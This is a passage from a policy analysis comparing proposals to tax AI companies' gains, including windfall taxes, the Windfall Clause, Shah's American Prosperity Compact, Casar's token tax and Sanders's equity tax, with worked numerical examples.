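Governments expected to collect about €28.7 billion for the two years, according to Agence Europe's *Energy price crisis*. Palansky's *Taxing windfall profits in the energy sector* calculates that the tax could have raised €73.8 billion, and finds evidence that large multinationals moved profits to countries where it did not apply. Avoidance may not explain the whole gap, since governments had some freedom over how to tax these companies.

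A company can move profits to a low-tax country by having a subsidiary there own a patent or lend money, and collect fees or interest from the company's other subsidiaries. Tax Observatory's *When Extractive Profits End up in Tax Havens* (2026) estimates that oil and mining multinationals have about 12% of their profits in low-tax countries, and about 20% of the extra profits they make in a boom. A chip designer or AI lab can probably move a larger share, because its profits depend on designs, software and trained models rather than on what it digs out of the ground.

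The money was also slow to arrive. By the end of June 2024, governments had collected €16.5 billion for 2022 and €9.7 billion for 2023, and the European Commission expected some to continue collecting after that. If an AI windfall tax were similarly delayed, revenue arriving in 2029 would be too late to support an office worker who lost a job in 2027.

### Why Norway can charge so much

Norway has had a special tax on oil profits since 1975. As of January 2022, the rate was 56% on top of the ordinary corporate tax. Companies could deduct an extra 21% of their capital costs and carry losses forward with interest. The state also refunded the tax value of losses from exploration, so a company that drilled a dry hole got part of its money back. Refunding losses remedies the problem of the ten labs and makes a very high rate on the successful fields easier for investors to accept.

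Norway also has the advantage that its oil can't be moved, so a company that wants it has to drill there and pay Norwegian tax. Hebous and colleagues count at least 32 countries with excess profits taxes on oil, gas or mining, at an average rate of 25% once a project earns more than about 14%.

AI companies have more choice about where to locate than oil companies do. They cannot move a finished data center, but they can build the next one in another country. An AI lab's trained model is a set of files, and a subsidiary almost anywhere can own the rights to it. If Norway taxed AI labs as it taxes oil fields, it would raise little money, because few AI labs are based there.

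Hebous and colleagues suggest that countries divide a company's worldwide excess profit according to where its customers are, and each tax its share. A chipmaker with $50 billion of excess profit and 30% of its sales in the United States would pay US tax on $15 billion, wherever it had recorded the profit. Customers are much harder to move than patents. However, one country acting alone would probably breach its tax treaties, and a joint agreement could take years.

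The Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes a global tax on corporate profits, with higher rates for the most profitable companies. The tax would build on the existing international plan for a minimum corporate tax. In *How to Tax AI Profits*, Poleg borrows a different part of Norway's system, the public fund. He wants the US to put part of its tax revenue from technology booms into a fund that politicians couldn't routinely draw on. The fund would invest the money and provide insurance for bad years.

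### The Windfall Clause

In 2019, years before any AI lab had much revenue, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues proposed in *The Windfall Clause* that AI companies sign a binding promise to give away part of any extremely large profits. They wanted the money to benefit humanity broadly, for example by supporting people who lose their jobs to automation.

The promise works like an income tax with brackets set as percentages of world output. A company owes nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that. In the paper's example, a company makes a $5 trillion profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes $24 billion from the 1% bracket and $464 billion from the 20% bracket, for a total of $488 billion, or just under a tenth of its profit.

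A company might agree to this because the expected cost is low when it signs. O'Keefe and colleagues suppose that the company has a 1% chance of ever earning such profits and discount future payments at 10% a year, which gives an expected cost of $649 million in today's terms. That is about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015. They argue that the low expected cost also makes the promise legal, since US courts judge a board's decision by what it could expect at the time. They compare the promise to share options, which look cheap when a company grants them but can later be worth billions.

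*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the idea to a model of companies racing to build very powerful AI, where pursuing the prize also risks a disaster. In this model too, signing the clause costs the companies little, for the same reason. If they all sign, the prize is smaller, so they should have less reason to take risks to win it.

The low cost was a good argument in 2019, but the cost is low only if the windfall is unlikely. With a 20% chance instead of 1%, the same calculation puts it at about $13 billion. The companies with the best prospects now have the most to lose by signing, and a board would find it harder to call the promise a modest donation.

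The brackets are also far too high for Shah's purpose. World output is about $110 trillion, so a company would owe nothing on its first $110 billion of annual profit and 1% on profit between $110 billion and $1.1 trillion. Anthropic and OpenAI would therefore owe nothing. At the rate of its latest quarter, Nvidia would make a net profit of $261 billion a year. If it had signed and all of that counted as AI profit, it would owe $1.5 billion, or 0.6% of its profit.

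O'Keefe and colleagues accepted the objection that taxing the windfall might be better overall. They replied that a promise needs the consent of only a few companies, whereas a tax needs a political majority, and that money from a promise could go to people in any country. They also worried that companies would get around the promise through loopholes or accounting, and the methods that hide profits from a tax inspector would probably work here too.

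The idea came back in 2026. Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood included voluntary windfall clauses in a January paper on taxing an AI economy, according to djarid's critical response, *Why Brookings Gets AI Taxation Wrong* (2026). Jason Valenti, a product manager in Pennsylvania, proposed a version that would begin when a company's profits reach 0.25% of world output, about $275 billion, and rise to 25% of profits above 1% of world output. It would count all of a company's profits, so nobody would have to decide which came from AI. Valenti says the starting threshold is roughly three times what the most profitable companies in history have earned, but Nvidia's annual profits, at its latest quarterly pace, would be within about 5% of it.

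### Windfall taxes in the 2026 debate

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), Vanderbilt University's catalogue of AI taxes, lists a windfall profits tax as number 23. It groups the tax with others on AI companies and their products, and does not recommend any option over the others. According to its introduction, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are unprofitable and pay no federal corporate income tax, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia are very profitable and received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Both facts bear directly on how a windfall tax would work.

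Because of those breaks, lawmakers would have to choose between taxing the profit a company reports to shareholders and taxing its taxable profit. Suppose a company buys $40 billion of servers and reports a profit of $60 billion. Its accounts spread the cost of the servers over five years, so the reported profit is after subtracting only $8 billion of it. US tax law lets companies deduct the full cost of such equipment at once, which would reduce the taxable profit to $28 billion. With a 40% windfall tax on profit above a baseline of $14 billion, the company would owe $18.4 billion if the tax applied to reported profit and $5.6 billion if it applied to taxable profit. The company would have fewer deductions left in later years, but a temporary tax might have ended by then.

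Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Warner want to stop data centers from using that immediate deduction. Analysts at the Tax Foundation, a think tank that favors treating all investment alike, would rather keep it and tax the resulting profits, according to Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. Gordon and Patel think windfalls are hard to capture under the current US tax system and that substantial revenue could be years away. They prefer higher taxes on income from capital in general, which would cover gains from AI without anyone having to identify them.

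## The fuller plan Shah published in March 2026

In March 2026 Shah published a plan he named the American Prosperity Compact, which proposes two new taxes. One would apply to the value each company adds, and the other would rise as a company replaced workers with AI. Neither is a windfall tax. Shah would spend the money on displaced workers and on a fund that pays a dividend to every American.

The plan is the third part of *The Global Intelligence Crisis*, Shah's essay series on Substack. During the February sell-off, a host of the online talk show TBPN asked him what he would have done differently if he had known how many people would read the Citrini note. Shah said he would have finished "the third piece where I talk about solutions", which he hoped to publish that week. He published it several weeks later, and it drew much less attention. The *Alap Shah* page on Reletter, a newsletter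 directory, shows 508 beside the first essay on his Substack and 106 beside the third (presumably likes).

### Two bills that exist only in the story

The two bills that politicians debate in the Citrini note are fictional. The "Transition Economy Act" would combine payments to displaced workers with borrowing and a tax on AI computing power. The more radical "Shared AI Prosperity Act" would pay households dividends from what Citrini Research calls "something between a sovereign wealth fund and a royalty on AI-generated output". A sovereign wealth fund is a state-owned pool of investments, and a royalty is a payment to an owner for the use of its property.

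The fictional government needs a new source of money because it mostly taxes people's pay. By early 2028 its revenue is 12% below official projections, just as more people need help. Unemployment benefits are of limited use because they are designed for people who will soon return to work at close to their old wage.

Congress has passed neither bill by the end of the story. The right calls the payments Marxism and warns that taxing computing power would give China the lead in AI. The left suspects that the big AI companies will help draft the tax and shape it in their own favor. Meanwhile, protesters block the entrances to OpenAI's and Anthropic's San Francisco offices for three weeks.

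On TBPN, a host read out a criticism that called the note "the most Marxist piece of financial analysis". Shah replied that Marx "got a lot of things right very early", and that "Marxist" can simply mean understanding how capital and labor interact.

Shah's own plan keeps the central idea of each fictional bill: payments to displaced workers and a public dividend. The tax on computing power does not appear in annode's account of the plan.

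### What the Compact contains

The Compact has four parts, which Shah calls the Foundation, the Circuit Breaker, the Backstop and the Accelerator. The blogger annode, who opposes most of the plan, describes the Accelerator as deregulation. The other three contain the taxes, the payments, the dividend fund and some automatic triggers for government spending, but annode does not say which part each belongs to. Judging by the name, the triggers probably belong to the Circuit Breaker. Annode gives no tax rates, thresholds or sums and, as a critic, may give the taxes more prominence than Shah did.

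The Accelerator would loosen occupational licensing, the rules that require a state's permission to work in certain trades. A laid-off office worker could then move into a licensed trade with less delay and expense. The Accelerator would also reform scope-of-practice rules, such as those that decide what a nurse may do without a doctor, and speed up the building of energy supplies.

Shah had previewed other measures on 11 March, in a debate on a podcast from the investment firm ARK. According to The Brainstorm's *AI Debate With Citrini Report Co-Author* (2026), he wanted to separate health insurance and other benefits from employment, retrain people across the whole population, and correct a tax system that taxes labor more heavily than AI. An American employer pays $7,650 in payroll taxes on a $100,000 salary, and the worker pays the same amount, but a company owes no payroll tax on $100,000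 spent on AI.

Shah came closest to naming a trigger when he spoke on TBPN. If white-collar jobs decline by 2% a year, he said, "I think we can skate through", but a decline of 4% or 5% a year would require much faster action. Because a permanent decline in jobs is a net loss, this suggests that the 5% figure from his Bloomberg interview may also refer to net losses. However, he also told TBPN that 5% of people "might get fired" within a couple of years, which sounds more like a count of layoffs.

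A net loss of 5% over 18 months is about 3.3% a year, which falls between his two thresholds. White-collar employment outside health and education has barely changed over the past year, so a trigger set at 4% would still be far from being met.

### Why a tax on value added

A company's value added is its sales minus what it buys from other companies. The remainder pays its workers, lenders and owners, so a value-added tax covers wages as well as profits. It is unclear whether Shah's version follows this standard definition, but the definition shows why he might want such a tax.

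The Citrini note describes an imaginary company that cuts its wage bill from $100 million to $70 million and raises its AI spending from $5 million to $20 million. If it also had sales of $150 million, other purchases of $20 million and no debt, its profit would rise from $25 million to $40 million, but its value added would fall from $125 million to $110 million, because it would be buying more of the work from other companies. The extra $15 million it spends on AI would add the same amount to the value added by its AI suppliers and their own suppliers. A 5% tax on the value added by all these companies would raise $6.5 million both before and after the layoffs, provided all of them are in the United States. A payroll tax on the company would lose 30% of its base.

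A value-added tax could protect public revenue when AI replaces workers. It would not discourage the replacement, since it treats a dollar of wages and a dollar of AI spending alike. It also would not remove the imbalance Shah complains about unless the government cut payroll taxes too. In European countries, which have charged value-added taxes for decades, shoppers bear most of the cost through higher prices, a drawback for someone who wants to support consumer spending. The payments to displaced workers would have to more than make up for those higher prices.

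### Who would pay under each tax

According to Bloomberg Law's report of his interview, Shah wanted to tax those who had gained from AI, but under the Compact a company could owe tax without having gained anything. The table shows how the tax would apply to four invented companies.

| Company | Windfall tax | Value-added tax | Displacement tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker with record profits that is still hiring | Pays heavily | Pays | Probably pays nothing |
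| Bank that replaces clerks but passes the savings to customers | Pays nothing | Pays | Pays |
| Retailer that replaces office staff and still makes a small loss | Pays nothing | Pays, if its wages exceed its loss | Pays |
| Supermarket with normal profits that does not use AI | Pays nothing | Pays | Pays nothing |

Anthropic would owe a simple value-added tax for the third quarter if its payroll exceeded its $567 million operating loss. OpenAI would almost certainly owe nothing, because its payroll would have to exceed a loss of $10.9 billion.

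The displacement tax comes closer to the tax on each automated job that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas recommend. In their ten-company example, that tax is $31,500 a job, so an employer that saves $70,000 by giving a job to AI would still do it, but one that saves only $30,000 would keep the worker. Shah's tax differs in that its rate would rise as a company replaced more people. It would raise less money the more jobs it saved, which is one reason to add a second tax.

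Measuring displacement would be difficult. If the tax applied only to layoffs, employers could avoid it by leaving posts empty, which is how Shah expects many jobs to be lost. If it applied to any reduction in staff, a company that shrank because it lost customers would pay too.

The displacement tax also fits awkwardly with the position Shah took in the debate of 11 March. The Brainstorm reports that he and the other speakers agreed that regulation should help people through the change without slowing the use of AI. A tax that rises as AI replaces workers would slow some uses of AI, although a tax is not a regulation.

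### A dividend for every American

Shah modeled his American AI Dividend Fund on the Alaska Permanent Fund, which the state created in 1976 to save part of its oil revenue. The fund invests oil royalties in bonds, shares, property and infrastructure. It has paid residents part of the earnings every year since 1983, according to *Alaska Permanent Fund*, a profile by the International Forum of Sovereign Wealth Funds.

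That seven-year gap matters for Shah's purpose. Suppose the AI taxes put $100 billion into a new fund that pays out 5% of its value each year. The first dividend would be $5 billion, or about $15 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. Alaska paid $1,000 per person in 2025. To match that nationally, a fund with the same payout rate would need $6.8 trillion, about three times what Anthropic was worth on 3 December.

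The government could instead pay out the $100 billion immediately, at $294 per person. Paying only the 4.1 million people who would lose their jobs under Shah's 5% figure would give them about $24,000 each. A universal dividend spreads the gains from AI widely but does little for someone who has just lost a $90,000 salary, so the plan's direct payments to displaced workers matter much more in the short run.

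Alaska's royalties are payment for oil the state owns. The federal government does not own the AI models, so Shah's fund would depend on Congress continuing to tax AI companies. In the Citrini story, the "Shared AI Prosperity Act" is meant to avoid this problem by giving the public a claim on the returns from AI infrastructure.

### How Shah defended his views

Shah has mostly argued that redistribution would be good for the AI industry too. "The winners should win," he told TBPN, but he wants taxes to spread the gains if AI is what displaces people. Without that redistribution, he expects an economic crisis, after which investors would finance much less AI. This is a sensible argument to put to the labs, which depend on investors' money. It also undercuts the Citrini note, because a shortage of finance would slow a loop that supposedly has no brake.

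The hosts asked about a sales job at Anthropic in France. By their figures, the company would spend €530,000, of which the state would get €340,000 and the employee €190,000. Shah guessed that US government spending could reach France's level in five to seven years if his scenario came to pass, and accepted that taxes would then be roughly as high. Government spending is about 57% of GDP in France and somewhat under 40% in the United States. Closing that gap would take nearly $6 trillion a year at the US economy's present size, far more than any plausible tax on windfalls could raise. Shah answered that the economy could grow to several times its present size, leaving everyone better off even at French tax rates.

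In the ARK debate, Brett Winton argued for optimism, saying that the money companies save on staff goes into investment, data centers and the growth of the labs. The example in The Brainstorm is a company that cuts its wage bill from $100 million to $70 million and spends the other $30 million on AI. This example supports his argument better than the Citrini version, in which only half of the $30 million goes to AI suppliers. But such a company saves nothing overall, so it would switch only if AI did more or better work than the people it replaced.

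Shah replied that new companies would need far fewer employees for each dollar of revenue. This is a good answer on jobs, but it doesn't rebut Winton's point about total spending. If both are right, the economy grows while fewer people earn a salary from it, and the case for Shah's taxes depends on how the gains are shared.

Winton also argued that the crisis in the note, with 10% unemployment, a 30% fall in share prices and a housing crash, could not happen in an economy growing by 10% a year. That is probably true, but in the Citrini story the boom comes first and the economy is shrinking by 2027.

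At the time, bettors on the prediction market Kalshi put the chance of the Citrini crisis at 16%. Shah thought that was too high, but said even a 10% chance would justify serious preparation. Automatic triggers suit such a risk, because spending that starts only if jobs disappear costs little if they don't. A permanent new tax on every company is harder to justify by a crisis that Shah himself thinks unlikely.

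After the Compact appeared, Shah argued on Hidden Forces that new corporate taxes and an AI dividend fund will become politically necessary as workers' share of national income falls. He expects both main US parties to move left on redistribution while remaining divided over culture. This is more hopeful than the Citrini story, in which the parties are still arguing when the money runs short. He also described buying AI shares as, in effect, a bet against the American consumer. A dividend fund would give consumers a small share of the gains if that bet succeeded.

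### "The Compact Is the Cage"

The blogger annode makes the most detailed criticism of the plan, and accepts Shah's diagnosis but not his remedy. Annode has also written a novel about a state that keeps idle citizens docile with a monthly credit, and thinks the Compact would create something similar.

One objection is that companies would leave. Shah writes that a "moderately higher rate will not meaningfully deter corporate investment" when the opportunities are so large, but also that the plan needs "stronger global tax coordination" to stop companies from easily moving profits to countries without such a tax. A tax can raise useful money even if some companies avoid it, so the blogger goes too far in taking the call for coordination as an admission that every major economy would have to agree, and that one defector, such as Ireland or Singapore, would ruin the scheme. Value-added taxes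 usually apply where the customer is, so companies can't escape them by moving their head offices. The displacement tax is easier to avoid, because an employer could move the jobs abroad before automating them.

annode also argues that the taxes would crush small firms. Large companies have tax lawyers and lobbyists, while a two-person company has neither. Shah himself celebrates AI for letting one person do the work of ten, so this objection hits something he cares about. Much depends on how the government measures displacement. A start-up that never had any staff has replaced nobody, and would owe nothing if the tax applied to cuts in a company's own workforce, which would give it an advantage over older rivals. But if the tax applied to companies with unusually few workers for their sales, the one-person firm would look like the worst offender. Exempting companies below a certain size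 would solve most of this.

The blogger cites the Affordable Care Act of 2010 as a precedent, saying it made health insurance harder for small businesses and pushed employees toward larger ones. Shah wants to separate health insurance from employment, which would help small firms because they would no longer have to match a big company's benefits to hire someone.

The deepest disagreement is about the dividend. Shah says it would make citizens "shareholders in the transition". annode replies that shareholders have a vote and a stake that can grow, while people living on a government check depend on whoever controls the fund. Scott Santens, a well-known campaigner for universal basic income, lent this some support by thanking Shah in a comment on the essay for including a basic income "even if you just described it as an AI dividend".

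Nobody could live on a dividend of Alaska's size, so the warning about dependence applies only to a much larger one. The point about control is stronger, because politicians could change the payment or use it to win votes. Shah's plan would need rules to prevent that. Shah shares the worry about idleness, and admits to "the fear of losing a sense of purpose" even though he has no money worries. On TBPN he was more cheerful, predicting that leisure would be the biggest growth industry if people no longer had to work all day.

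annode would drop the taxes and the fund, keep the Accelerator, and give people minimal support on condition that they work, retrain, care for someone or build something. A displaced accountant could then start a one-person firm. But the blogger agrees with Shah that AI leaves displaced professionals no higher kind of work to move into. If so, that accountant would be competing with the same software that took the old job, and so would every other accountant with the same idea.

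## How the other AI taxes proposed in 2026 compare

A company with no profit owes no windfall tax, even if its sales and share price are rising fast. Most of the other AI taxes that American politicians proposed in 2026 avoid this problem by taxing something other than profit, such as sales, shares or electricity. That choice determines who pays and how soon the government has money for people who have lost their jobs.

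Two surveys of the options came out in October: Brookings' *Taxing artificial intelligence* (2026), by Elena Patel and Aparna Mathur, and Vanderbilt's catalogue. Ramzanali sorts Vanderbilt's 34 taxes by who would pay them. Ten would fall on data centers, ten on AI companies and their products, five on businesses and wealthy people in general, four on employers that automate, three on the collection of data and two on chips.

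Suppose an AI lab sells $60 billion of AI a year and loses $2 billion, while its market value doubles from $1 trillion to $2 trillion. Anthropic's recent figures are similar. The lab rents data centers that draw two gigawatts of power around the clock. The table shows what it would owe under five proposals. The 5% stake is only an illustration.

| Proposal | What the lab pays on | What the lab would owe |
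|---|---|---|
| Windfall tax | Profit above a baseline | Nothing |
| Electricity tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | Power used by its data centers | $175 million a year, if the data-center owners pass it on |
| Casar's token tax, at its starting rates | AI use or AI revenue | $1.8 billion a year |
| Voluntary public stake of 5% | Whatever it agrees to | Shares worth $100 billion, once |
| Sanders's equity tax | Its own shares | Shares worth $1 trillion, once |

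### Sharing a gain or discouraging a layoff

Shah wants to protect household income when jobs disappear. A tax can help by taking money from those who gain from AI and giving it to households, or by making it more expensive to replace workers. Gordon and Patel criticize lawmakers for debating which tax to choose before agreeing on its purpose.

A tax that shares out a gain works best if companies cannot lower their bill by changing what they do, whereas one that discourages layoffs works only if they do change, and it may then collect less. Suppose employers could replace 1,000 workers with AI, and the yearly saving per job rises evenly from nothing for the first to $100,000 for the last. They replace a worker only if the saving is larger than the tax.

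| Yearly tax per replaced worker | Jobs kept | Jobs lost | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 100 | 900 | $9 million |
| $50,000 | 500 | 500 | $25 million |
| $90,000 | 900 | 100 | $9 million |

The highest tax saves nine times as many jobs as the lowest but raises the same amount. The lack of extra revenue matters a great deal if the government has promised a dividend to every household, but hardly matters if the money goes only to displaced workers, because there is always enough to pay each of them the full tax charged for replacing them. A tax on replacing workers also collects nothing from a chipmaker that is still hiring, even if it has gained more from AI than anyone else.

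A windfall tax can take a large part of the chipmaker's gain, but it gives employers no reason to keep workers. Shah's March plan combines a displacement tax with a broader tax, and the combination is meant both to capture such gains and to encourage employers to keep workers.

Ramzanali cites a June poll in which 69% of working-class voters supported a tax on large corporations that replace people, with the revenue used to help workers. The best-known bills in Congress would instead tax the companies that supply AI.

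### Casar's tax on AI use

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act on 6 August. It would tax companies that develop large AI models or sell access to them. Each company would pay the larger of two amounts, 2% of the market value of the tokens its models process or 3% of its revenue from AI services, including some deals with affiliated companies. Those rates apply while unemployment is 5% or less and rise with unemployment above that level, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*.

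The lab in the example would owe 3% of its $60 billion in sales, or $1.8 billion. It would owe more under the token calculation only if its tokens were worth more than $90 billion, which could happen if it gave a lot of AI away. Casar told The New York Times in *The A.I. Token Tax* that he included both measures so that companies could not cut their tax by redefining a token.

Casar's tax would raise money much sooner than a windfall tax. In *Tax AI to Create Jobs*, Casar (2026) points out that the tax would still raise money if employers fire people before AI companies make a profit. Based on their third-quarter revenue, Anthropic and OpenAI would together have owed about $800 million, while a tax on their operating profits would have raised nothing.

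He also wants the tax to slow layoffs. A company that replaces a worker with AI stops paying payroll tax on that worker, and he thinks a tax on AI would begin to offset that saving. At the starting rates, it would offset very little. If AI costing $30,000 a year replaces a worker paid $100,000, the employer saves $7,650 in payroll tax. Even if the lab passes on the whole 3% tax, the employer pays only $900 more for the AI. A rate of 25.5% would offset the payroll-tax saving, but the employer would still save more than $60,000 on the salary. The tax on Citrini's $200-a-month agent would be $72 a year.

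The tax also applies when AI helps people without replacing them. A law firm whose lawyers use AI to summarize documents would face the same price increase as an insurer that used it to replace claims staff. The bill excludes some research and nonprofit uses, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*. Under a separate rule for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, the company running the model would pay the tax if it used the model to reduce its workforce costs, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office. Tax inspectors would then have to decide why a company had cut its staff, which is also the main difficulty with Shah's displacement tax.

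Many economists would rather tax corporate profits than something businesses use in production. Casar replied in the New York Times interview that AI use would grow as unemployment grew, whereas profits might have nothing to do with AI. But AI sales have risen sharply this year while unemployment has fallen, so AI use is a poor guide to how many people need help. Casar also links the tax rate to unemployment, which makes more sense.

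The bill uses the U-4 measure of unemployment, according to PolicyRisk. Unlike the official rate, U-4 includes people who have given up looking because they think there is no work for them. That is sensible because some displaced professionals may stop looking. But U-4 would still count as employed Citrini's product manager, who now drives for Uber at a quarter of the old salary. If three-quarters of Shah's 4.1 million displaced workers found other jobs, official unemployment would be only 4.7%, so the tax might stay at or near its starting rates even if most of them had taken large pay cuts.

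The revenue would fund a Work Protection Administration, modeled on the New Deal agency that employed millions of Americans during the Great Depression. States, cities, tribes, schools and nonprofits would compete for grants to hire people in fields such as child care, elder care and construction. The jobs would be full-time, at 30 hours a week or more, with health insurance and at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. If each job cost $60,000 a year, the example lab's tax would pay for 30,000 of them.

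A public job replaces part of a lost salary, and workers would probably spend most of what they earn. But a job takes longer to arrive than a check, because someone has to apply for the grant, win it and recruit. Casar finds a small universal income "dystopic" and thinks Americans want to work. Shah would instead pay displaced workers directly, which suits a laid-off accountant who cannot do construction work or who needs to pay the mortgage next month.

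Some technology leaders support taxing AI use. Bill Gates has called for taxes on tokens and robots, and Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company would be willing to pay a 10% tax on its token use. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from model use, the same as Casar's starting rate on revenue. He admitted that this was against his own financial interest. Osmonbekov asked Anthropic and OpenAI whether they support the proposed taxes, and neither answered.

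The House referred Casar's bill, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, to its committees on education and the workforce and on taxation (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### Sanders's tax paid in shares

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act on 18 June. It would make AI companies give half of their equity to the public in newly issued shares. Two law professors, Jeremy Bearer-Friend of George Washington University and Sarah Polcz of the University of California, Davis, had developed the idea. In *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* (2026), they call the bill the first AI tax in history.

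American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that a company with 100 shares would issue another 100 and give them to the Treasury. The existing owners would keep all their shares but own only half of the company. To give the government a fraction s of the company, a company with N shares has to issue N × s/(1 − s) new ones. A 50% stake doubles the number of shares, while a 5% stake increases it by 5.3%.

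The example lab would pay so much because the equity tax would take half of the company, a stake worth $1 trillion. The lab's owners have gained $1 trillion in a year, although the lab has earned no profit. The lab would not need cash to pay the tax. Bearer-Friend and Polcz also argue that a tax on shares reaches a company's global business better than an income tax does, because a share is a claim on all of that business. This makes the tax harder to escape by moving profits to a subsidiary in Ireland.

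In *Sharing the Algorithm*, Bearer-Friend and Polcz give several reasons for public ownership besides revenue. AI companies trained their models on the public's writing, pictures and conversations, mostly without permission, so the two argue that the public deserves a share of the result. Displaced workers would share in the profits of the software that replaced them. Public shareholders could also press the companies to make their models less discriminatory.

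The argument about training data applies much better to AI labs than to chipmakers, which do not use people's writing to make their chips. But the bill covers chips, data centers and robots as well as large AI models, so it would reach all three groups that Shah expects to gain the most. The tax would apply to any company with more than $200 million a year in revenue from these activities, so a start-up whose revenue from them grew from $199 million to $201 million would go from owing no tax under the bill to owing half of the company.

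Companies with other businesses, such as Amazon and Microsoft, would have to split off their AI operations within 90 days. Leddy notes in *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* that the separated companies could not share directors or own each other's shares. The split would solve the problem of distinguishing a cloud company's AI profits from the rest, but 90 days is very little time to break up some of the largest companies in the world.

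Sanders calls the tax in the U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* a one-time tax, but the text also applies it to any shares a company issues later, including those it gives to staff. When Anthropic sold 980 million shares in November, it would have had to give the public fund another 980 million. If the example lab later raised $20 billion from investors, the fund would get as many new shares as the investors without paying for them. The earlier private shareholders would lose about $10 billion. This would hurt labs that are still losing money the most, because they depend on selling shares to pay for their computing. Bearer-Friend and Polcz had proposed a tax that companies pay only once, at a rate that would not give the government a controlling stake.

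#### Where the cash would come from

Sanders estimates that the fund would own shares worth $7 trillion. The bill would let Congress spend 5% of their value each year, or $350 billion, enough to pay every American just over $1,000. Alaska paid its residents roughly the same amount per person in 2025. Unlike Shah's fund, this one would not have to build up slowly from tax revenue.

But the fund would need cash to make those payments. *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reports that the fund could not sell its shares and that Sanders said the money would come from company dividends. The fund's half of the example lab would have to yield $50 billion a year. Since the lab would normally pay the same dividend on every share, it would have to pay out $100 billion, far more than its total sales. At its latest quarterly pace, even Nvidia returns only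 about 3% of its market value to shareholders each year, including share buybacks, which would bring no cash to a fund that cannot sell.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz suggested in their original article that the fund could borrow against its shares. If it borrowed $50 billion at the end of each year against its half of the lab, at 5% interest, it would owe about $630 billion after ten years. That could work if the shares kept rising, but the government can already borrow to help displaced workers without owning half of an AI company. In a later essay, *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, they also mention selling some shares regularly. That would be simpler, but Congress would have to drop the ban on sales.

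The equity tax would therefore give the public a large part of the gains from AI, but little cash at first from companies like the example lab. It would appeal to someone with Shah's fears mainly as insurance. If AI takes people's jobs and makes its owners rich, the public's shares become more valuable just as more people need help. But the shares may also fall, as Anthropic's did by a third soon after its listing. Sanders told the Associated Press (2026) that "we're not going to lose any money" if the AI boom ends badly. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, but households that had come to rely on the yearly payment would lose part of it.

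#### Using the votes to save jobs

Sanders also hopes that public shareholders would stop decisions that lead to widespread job losses. A seven-person commission would vote the shares and choose company directors, who would have to promote workers' welfare and public safety even at the other shareholders' expense. But most of the layoffs Shah fears would be at banks, insurers and other companies that buy AI, where the fund would have no votes. An AI lab's directors could protect those jobs only by raising its prices or refusing to sell certain products, and customers might then go to a foreign lab.

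Ownership could even give the public a reason to favor automation. If AI companies earn more when their customers replace people, every American who receives a payment from the fund gains a little from other people's layoffs.

The American Action Forum, a center-right think tank, worries that rival companies might start to behave alike because the fund would put directors with the same official goals on their boards. The bill forbids the commission to coordinate competitors, but the think tank doubts that anyone could enforce this.

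The courts might also block the tax. The Congressional Research Service warned in August that the bill could face constitutional challenges, according to IANS's *US bill seeks 50% stake in AI companies* (2026). Bearer-Friend and Polcz expect shareholders to argue that the government is seizing their property. If a court agreed, the government would have to pay a fair price, which for half of the example lab would be $1 trillion. The professors cite a 1929 Supreme Court decision that let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. That decision supports collecting a tax in something other than money, but half of a company is a much bigger demand.

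Sanders's bill has been in committee since the day he introduced it, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). It will lapse in January, as will Casar's bill. Mollenkamp thought Sanders's bill was unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

### A public stake by agreement

OpenAI proposed a "public wealth fund" in April, two months before the Sanders bill, to give every citizen a stake in the growth from AI. President Trump has also said he likes the idea of AI companies giving "pieces" of themselves to the public. After Sanders announced his bill, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, met him and agreed in principle with some public ownership, but they disagreed widely on how much. Trump and Altman then indicated that the administration was working on a voluntary arrangement.

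The size and form of the stake matter more than the principle. If the example lab gave the public 5% of its shares, the stake would be worth $100 billion. Paying out 5% of that value each year would give each American about $15. Sanders told the Associated Press he suspected that Altman and Trump had something closer to 5% of profits in mind. In that case, the public would get nothing from a lab that makes no profit, as under a windfall tax.

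Bearer-Friend and Polcz think a voluntary deal would probably give the public non-voting shares or a contract for part of the revenue, and that a later administration could cancel it. They also suspect that companies would get lighter regulation in return, and call the arrangement a form of corruption. That charge is harsh, because nobody has shown that such a trade took place, but a company that negotiates its gift in private with the government that regulates it has the opportunity to make one. Bearer-Friend and Polcz add that a law would protect AI companies too, because all of them would face the same published rules instead of having to stay on good terms with the president.

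But making the stake compulsory would not remove the conflict of interest. Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Leddy's readers that the government cannot stay neutral toward companies it partly owns, because it also buys from, taxes and investigates them. The conflict grows with the stake. If a new safety rule reduced the value of AI companies by 10%, Sanders's fund would lose $700 billion and the yearly payment would fall by about $100 a person.

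Shareholders who agree to a voluntary stake are unlikely to sue, which is a real advantage. But Shah needs something the government can count on when jobs disappear, and a company in trouble is free to offer less.

### Warren's tax on data-center electricity

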